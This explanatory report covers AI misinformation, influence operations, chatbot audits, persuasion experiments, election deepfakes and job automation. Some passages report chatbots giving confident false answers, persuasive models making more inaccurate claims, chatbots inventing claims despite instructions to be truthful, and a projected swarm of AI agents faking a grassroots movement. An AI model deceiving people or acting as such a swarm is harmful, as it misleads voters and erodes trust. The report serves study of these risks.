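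The respondents' forecasts about work were much less dramatic than talk of mass unemployment. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that every human occupation could be fully automated by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. The survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2164. A forecast that moves by 48 years in one year is a weak guide, and both surveys came before today's agents. Job loss could also become painful long before every occupation was automated.

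Some AI researchers told Scientific American that the survey results leaned towards alarm, a criticism that applies mostly to the figures on extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents a survey in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about an existential threat, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. The two results are compatible because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year. The 2-point gap between misinformation and jobs is too small to support a ranking.

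Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024, possibly the same one, in which 77% of researchers named misinformation and fake news among their top concerns, ahead of the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The gap between 77% and 9% shows that question format affects experts' answers as strongly as the public's. With either format, misinformation is among researchers' main worries.

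### Where experts and the public differ

Experts and the public agree most about misinformation, which both groups rank at or near the top whenever it is listed. They also seem to agree about cyberattacks, since Americans ranked hacking first in an October 2026 poll and the Delphi panel named weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other concern.

Experts and the public appear to disagree about job loss. It usually ranks near the top in American polls, but on the Delphi panel it was outside the top five both by severity and as a concern. Part of the gap comes from the panel's list of risks, which puts the "devaluation of human effort" and the concentration of wealth under separate headings. The two groups were also judging different things. A person answering a poll may be thinking about their own mortgage, while the study's scale measures total harm. If 100,000 people each lost $50,000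 in wages, the total of $5 billion would be "severe" on that scale, well short of catastrophic.

Experts disagree with one another about extinction and runaway AI at least as much as they disagree with the public. The Delphi specialists ranked dangerous capabilities highest for severity, but few researchers in Responsible AI UK's survey chose existential risk as their main worry. Americans usually rank it low.

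Researchers are more hopeful about AI overall than the American public. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, 54% of researchers said AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 9% said the reverse, while in June 2026 a majority of Americans felt more concerned than excited. The questions differed and were asked two years apart, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Experts are still concerned about who controls AI. The Delphi panel held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly all the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. This fits the polls in which Americans asked for safety standards and put little trust in AI companies.

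## How AI produces and spreads false information

AI contributes to false information in three ways. People use it to deceive others, AI assistants such as ChatGPT make mistakes when they answer questions, and propagandists publish websites hoping that assistants will repeat their claims. Each problem needs its own remedies, because a ban on deepfakes, for example, would not stop an assistant from giving a voter the wrong deadline.

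### From a false claim to an audience

Before generative AI, a large disinformation campaign needed a large staff. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The campaign reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but a campaign can reach many people without influencing them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

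A misinformation campaign follows the same steps with or without AI. Someone writes a false claim, adapts it to an audience and posts it through accounts on a platform. The platform's algorithm then determines who sees it, and some of those people pay attention. AI reduces the effort of writing and adapting claims far more than the effort of getting them noticed.

The best measurement of what happens when AI makes propaganda easier to write comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Its operators mostly copied stories from other outlets until 20 September, when they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories with a political slant and to score which ones were worth using. Some published articles revealed this because they included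 the model's notes about its instructions. (Leaked prompts also exposed a second campaign, which *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) analyses.) After the change, DC Weekly posted 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the period before AI. In a survey, 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before and after the change and found the site equally credible in both periods.

Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure is the average number of topics per article, which is weak evidence of the range across the whole site. A more telling finding is that AI let the operators translate Russian state media and change the tone of mainstream stories.

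The study did not measure whether the extra articles attracted more readers. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the site's false story that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought yachts. The rewritten articles probably served mostly to make the site look like a real newspaper, and the yacht story's spread still depended on people wanting to share it.

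AI also makes messages easier to adapt. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make or counter online propaganda in Taiwan and India. AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and avoid detection, but deception was not its main use. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. Translating a message well does not identify the people who are open to it.

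When hundreds of accounts post the same sentence, a platform can find them by searching for it. AI can make them harder to find by rewording the sentence for each account. The claim is still repeated, and people tend to find repeated claims more believable. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines this tactic. Whoever runs the accounts still needs ones that platforms don't suspend and that real people follow.

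Algorithms choose posts largely by predicting what will hold users' attention. AI makes it easy to try many versions of a post and keep the ones that do well, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that uses free AI tools, emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. This suggests that the campaign finds it harder to get attention than to produce content.

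### What AI companies have caught

AI companies publish reports on influence operations that use their models. In an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write an article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash (The Diplomat, *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, 2025). OpenAI's investigators said in June 2025 that such operations had not generally gained more engagement by using AI.

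In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In January 2025, Google reported that influence operators had become more productive with its Gemini models but had not gained new capabilities. This finding does not show how many people the operators reached.

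These companies see only the campaigns that use their own models. An operator who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a private computer won't appear in their reports. The campaigns they catch may also be the clumsier ones.

### Swarms that imitate a movement

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that groups of AI agents could imitate a grassroots movement. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses as they come in. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

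The argument depends on how people judge what others think. Separate complaints from 50 residents about a new clinic are much better evidence of a problem than one complaint. If one operator controls all 50 accounts, the other 49 complaints add no evidence, but a reader who thinks they come from separate people will give them too much weight. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. A swarm could therefore make a fringe view look popular, and real people might then spread it further. The agents could also write in the style of several communities, so that the view appears to have support across political divides.

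Some parts of such a swarm already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes and fake news outlets in 2024 election campaigns. In the operation that Anthropic caught, Claude decided when accounts should like, share or comment on posts. But Schroeder and colleagues document no swarm that meets the full definition, and they call the harms they describe conditional. Thousands of personas that improve themselves and change a community's norms over months are still a projection. Much depends on the platforms, which lose users if bots overrun them but can also profit from fake engagement.

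### Mistakes by AI assistants

A language model generates text that is likely given its training and the question, and likely text can be false. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which helps with recent events but also brings in errors and outdated facts from the pages they find. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five models 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found that they were usually right. Their wrong answers had the same confident tone as their correct ones. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, weeks after he had resigned.

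Error rates vary widely between audits. The largest audit here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat known falsehoods and published its most recent rate in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Two other audits preceded the US elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers one by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) covers the other, by the company Forum AI.

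| Audit | Sample | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025; 2,709 answers from four free assistants to 30 news questions, in 14 languages | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Same audit | Same answers | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026; 11 chatbots, 10 false claims | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in NPR | October 2026; seven chatbots and AI search tools, real voters' questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
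| Same audit | Questions on how to vote | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, in Infobae | Published 2 November 2026; eight models, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 40% |

The 45% in the EBU audit counts answers with any significant problem, not only false ones. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim next to it, which affected 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The 271 journalists who scored the answers worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and those broadcasters want tighter rules for AI companies. The prompts also told assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most people don't do. Companies have replaced some of the models since the audit. In the BBC's tests,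 the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in this one.

NewsGuard's rate can jump from one audit to the next because each audit tests only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points. The rate rose from 20% in July 2025 (NewsGuard, *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) to 35% in August (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading, and some of its prompts imitate a user who believes the claim or wants help spreading it, so the rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions get false answers. Part of the rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later came from chatbots refusing fewer questions and searching the web more (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025).

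The overall error rates in the two election audits differ by a factor of about eight. Forum AI's figure is hard to interpret because AFP, the news agency that reported it, did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. Innovating for the Public Good found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through a programming interface. The researchers replied that they had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

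### Websites written for machines

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer from this, and from the sites' poor design, that the articles are meant mainly for the programs that collect text for AI models. A false story can enter an assistant's answers if a developer includes it in the text used to train the next model, or if the assistant finds it while searching the web.

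Propagandists have an advantage while a story is new. According to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate in late October 2026. The accusation came from a video that had probably been altered with AI. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checkers instead.

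How much risk this adds depends on what people would have read without AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in making that comparison. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context.

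NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. This gives context to an earlier Forum AI finding that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. An answer may also cite such an outlet to rebut its claim.

NPR's test was in English, and results in other languages may be worse. *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an earlier NewsGuard audit (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though it counted refusals as failures. Assistants make more errors where reliable reporting is scarce, according to a working paper by Wack that NPR describes. Propaganda may therefore work best on subjects that few journalists cover.

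### Was supply ever the bottleneck?

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people saw few of them. The minority who consumed a lot usually sought them out because the falsehoods suited their beliefs, so most additional falsehoods would go unseen. More convincing fakes would add little, because crude ones, such as an old photo with a new caption, already worked on people inclined to believe them. Personalised messages would still have to reach their intended readers.

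Much of the later evidence about deliberate campaigns supports them. The personas in the Anthropic case did not go viral, and Operation Overload has to ask fact-checkers for attention.

Their argument works less well for AI assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote already wants the answer, so a false answer doesn't have to compete for attention. More people are also using assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* used chatbots for news. In an American survey, two in five people had used AI tools to look up candidates or ballot questions.

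Cheaper production could also matter if it brings in new propagandists. C. Shawn Eib of the disinformation detection firm Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI lets many more firms sell influence services. These firms might target local elections or languages with few speakers, where they would face less competition. Swarms, if they work as projected, would also weaken Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument, because an algorithm could count the swarms' likes and replies as real demand. For ordinary social media posts, though, their argument is still stronger. Whether the falsehoods that reach people change their beliefs or votes is a separate question.

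### Labels, provenance marks and account removal

A label is a visible notice that AI made or altered something. It doesn't show whether the content is true. For example, a real photo with a false caption won't carry a label, though an honest campaign advert may. If platforms label only some AI-made fakes, people may trust the unlabelled ones more.

Provenance marks help software identify where content came from. Under the C2PA industry standard, a camera or AI tool attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and software can detect tampering with the record. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and platforms may strip it from uploads. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text. It can survive a screenshot, but rewriting a text can destroy it, and people who run open-weight models can often turn watermarking off. A missing mark therefore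 doesn't show that content is genuine.

Platforms find fake accounts by looking for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. AI makes these groups harder to detect by varying what the accounts write and when they post. If platforms make detection stricter, they may suspend real protesters who all post at once. Enforcement also varies by platform. Bluesky suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while researchers said X had taken "minimal action". Operators can also start again, as those behind DC Weekly did by launching similar sites after the BBC exposed it. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department have cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns.

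By late 2026, several places legally required AI content to be marked. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. They require AI providers to make synthetic content detectable by software, with extra time for systems already on the market. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. California's AI Transparency Act, which also had a start date of 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio from large providers, but not text. These marking rules are hard to enforce against a covert foreign operator,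 and they don't require an AI assistant's answers to be accurate.

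## Whether AI-made falsehoods and persuasion change beliefs and votes

In experiments, talking to a chatbot changes people's political opinions more than a typical advert or a champion debater does. Outside experiments, researchers have not shown that AI changed the result of any election. Both can be true because a message has to go through several steps before it changes a vote, and experiments skip some of them.

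### From exposure to a vote

Exposure means that a message reaches someone, for instance in their feed. A belief is something a person takes to be a fact, such as that a candidate took a bribe. An attitude is how much the person favours a candidate or policy, and a vote is what they finally do, which may be to stay at home. A message's effect can shrink at every step from exposure to vote. Many people scroll past the story about the bribe, and some who read it don't believe it. A woman who believes it may already have thought the candidate was corrupt, so her opinion of him stays the same. Or she may like him less and still vote for him because she likes his opponent even less.

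Suppose that an AI-made falsehood reaches one million voters and 10% of them pay attention. Of those 100,000 people, 2 in 100 change their vote, and half of these 2,000 change back before election day. The falsehood has then changed 1,000 votes:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 1,000

If all 1,000 voters switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 2,000 votes. That is too few to matter in most national elections, though George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. AI may also be responsible for fewer than 1,000 of the switches. If the campaign could have changed 800 votes with an old photo and a false caption, AI added only 200.

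Because the numbers are multiplied together, doubling the share of people who pay attention has the same effect as doubling the share who are persuaded. In practice, attention may matter more because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness across pieces of online content.

Most experiments measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote against that candidate.

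### Experiments with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and rated their agreement with that position before and after. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

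Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need to use the biggest models or get past their makers' safeguards.

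In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little but disagree about conversation. The British result on conversation is probably the better guide, because a very large sample can reveal a difference that a smaller one misses.

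Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones.

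The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues help explain why AI beat champion debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer beat debaters who had trained against it.

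Those experiments also provide the most direct evidence about false information. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. But the experiments measured support for policies, not whether people still believed a particular false claim afterwards.

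### Candidates, donations and fading effects

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot could change voters' opinions of candidates. During the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish campaigns, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those usually found for video adverts. The chatbots also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more.

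Participants' voting intentions changed too, but people who state an intention straight after a conversation have weeks to reconsider. The evidence on actual behaviour comes from an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, and either an AI or a professional canvasser asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either on a new donation. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also a much smaller commitment than voting against one's usual party.

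Opinions faded as well, though not completely.

| Experiments | Topic | Average effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policies in Britain | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Candidates in three countries | About 4 points in the US, 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
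| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policies in Britain | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (about 14%) after 5–10 months |

The experiments used different models and issues, so these figures don't form a single curve. But they suggest that a campaign would gain most from conversations in the last weeks before a vote. Human persuaders' effects lasted no better, and the researchers could no longer detect them in the 2026 follow-up.

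### What experiments leave out

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes in each policy conversation. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention without being paid. If 1% of the electorate had such a conversation and moved 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.1 points. The 2025 participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Some people evidently enjoy arguing with a chatbot, although these participants had all signed up for a paid survey first.

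Participants in experiments usually hear only one side. In a real campaign, the other party replies, newspapers check claims, and friends disagree. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out. A party with better AI, or with the only access to some group of voters, would keep an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

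A chatbot also can't persuade people who won't talk to it, and those who dislike the idea may never start. People who do start may still be persuaded even if they know they are talking to an AI. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so deception about the chatbot's purpose can't explain the effect. Earlier research has also found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

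Ordinary use of chatbots avoids part of this problem. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, some about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. But assistants usually aren't instructed to change anyone's mind, so the effect sizes from experiments don't apply directly. Repeated conversations might have a larger combined effect, or people might tire of them.

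### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

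The best-known deceptive case was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have done the same job. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it in the American campaign. AI didn't drive the spread of two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

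Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that AI added little in 2024, but their method has limits. A database of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody reported, including those in private messages. Their cost estimates also apply to one fake at a time. Making a video without AI for a few hundred dollars is affordable, but making a thousand that way would be expensive, and AI's main advantage is in producing fakes in bulk. They answer, as Simon, Altay and Mercier did, that adding to the supply of falsehoods changes little. Daepp and colleagues put more weight on social context, which they think determines whether a fake catches on.

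The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the American result. It attributed this partly to a shortage of data on how such content affects voters, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds.

Deepfakes can influence the people who see them. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which participants found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos and were swayed by them just as much. Real political videos usually have small effects, so matching them does not imply a large effect. The greater danger is that a deepfake can show a candidate doing something for which no real footage exists.

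### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used much more AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, Erika Fowler of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, said that spending on AI-generated adverts had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Much of the money came late, as Franz and Ridout (2026) had counted less than half that amount in early October in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

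More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers released an advert showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of James Talarico defacing a Bible, and Talarico also won. Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the adverts had not been decisive or memorable (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

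Those are informed opinions, not measurements. Polls had predicted a large Democratic victory, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost with any adverts. The AI adverts could have raised or lowered their vote share by a point. Paxton also won his party's primary, after an AI-generated advert supporting him showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Neither that victory nor his later defeat shows whether AI adverts work. To find out, researchers would need to compare voters who saw an advert with similar voters who didn't, ideally after a campaign had chosen at random where to show it.

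The midterms were also a poor test of convincing fakes, because many of the adverts were deliberately absurd. One voter in Texas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall what any of them were about. Future adverts could be more convincing even if campaigns disclose their use of AI no more often than they do now. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*), and Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser expects viewers to be unable to spot AI adverts by 2028.

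Foreign campaigns made little visible difference. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, cautioned in CNA that other operations may come to light later. The NHPR and CNA reports mainly cover adverts, articles and fake accounts, and include little about long conversations with chatbots, which had the largest effects in experiments.

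### When people doubt what is true

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because they give politicians an excuse to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to lying politicians the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who read or watched a report of a real scandal and then saw an invented response from the politician. In the false responses, the politician either argued that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, or called the story an attack by opponents and appealed to loyal supporters (EGAP, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*). The researchers compared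 these lies with other responses, such as an apology or silence.

Both lies increased support for the politician across party lines, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

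Much of this harm would exist without AI. A politician can call a newspaper article false without deepfakes, and an appeal to loyal supporters doesn't depend on technology. AI should help a liar most when the evidence is a recording, which used to be hard to fake, but Schiff and colleagues found little benefit in that case. Their experiments came before convincing AI video was widely available, though. People who have since seen many realistic fakes may be more willing to believe that a genuine video is fake, so the video experiments need repeating.

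Voters can't rely on a chatbot to check a recording, and a wrong answer could help a liar. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

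There is little evidence that AI has reduced trust in news more broadly. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that a slow loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and that it can't be seen in election results. He may be right, but trust in the news media had been falling in the United States for decades before generative AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. About 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. That figure measures worry rather than trust, and some of those people may trust established news outlets more because they are worried.

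### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the reduction was still there two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, so facts wouldn't change believers' minds.

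Most participants still believed their theory to some extent, and all had agreed to take part in a study. Someone who thinks AI companies are part of the conspiracy might refuse to talk to a chatbot or ignore what it wrote. The experiment therefore shows that evidence can change believers' minds when they engage with it, but not how many would engage with it on their own.

AI can also use the same ability to make people believe conspiracy theories, as Costello and other colleagues reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones, so chatbot users can't be expected to do much to protect themselves from falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on those who build and deploy the AI. Someone who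 wants to spread a conspiracy theory can instruct a model to argue for it, while the operator of a general assistant has reasons to keep it accurate.

In the Brennan Center's tests, popular assistants consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Luettgau and colleagues reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026) that people learned about as much from an AI as from searching the internet themselves. AI therefore adds little knowledge for people who would have searched the web anyway, but it could add more for people who would otherwise have looked up nothing.

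## How automating tasks can remove jobs

Economists usually study job loss from automation one task at a time, because a machine rarely takes over everything a worker does. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. If software enters the invoices, the effect on her job depends on how much time that frees and what her employer does with it.

### The task model

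The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model a job as a bundle of tasks in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over some of them, a firm needs fewer hours of labour to make the same amount. This is the displacement effect. But the firm's costs also fall. If it cuts its prices, it sells more and needs more people for the tasks machines can't do. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) explains that customers may also spend what they save on other things, which creates work in other industries. New technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as managing a company's website. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, and in their model new tasks always raise demand for labour.

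They then used industry data to estimate the strength of each effect. They attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. So even before today's AI, new tasks were making up for less of the work lost to automation.

### A firm with 100 workers

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and AI can do tasks that take up 40% of their hours. People still have to prepare and check the work, so AI saves only half of those hours. The firm then needs 20% less labour for each unit it makes (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20). If sales stayed the same, 80 workers would be enough.

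Now suppose the price also falls by 20%. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 0.8^(−e), and the number of workers the firm needs is:

100 × 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 100 × 0.8^(1−e)

At *e* = 0.5, customers buy 12% more and employment falls to about 89 workers. At *e* = 1, they buy 25% more and employment stays at 100. At *e* = 1.5, they buy 40% more and employment rises to about 112. The same software can therefore remove jobs in one industry and add them in another. Lower prices lead people to take more flights, for example, but have little effect on the number of funerals.

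The price falls by the full 20% only if wages are the firm's only cost, AI is free and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings. If wages are 60% of costs and the other costs don't change, the price falls by 12%, and at *e* = 1.5 the firm has about 97 workers instead of 112. If AI costs as much as the labour it replaces, or the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall and employment drops to 80, whatever the elasticity.

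The example also assumes that customers' incomes stay the same. That is reasonable for one firm but not for a whole economy, because people who lose their jobs spend less. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which each firm ignores how its own job cuts affect other firms' sales. If lost wages reduced demand for the example firm's product by 10%, the firm would employ about 101 workers instead of 112.

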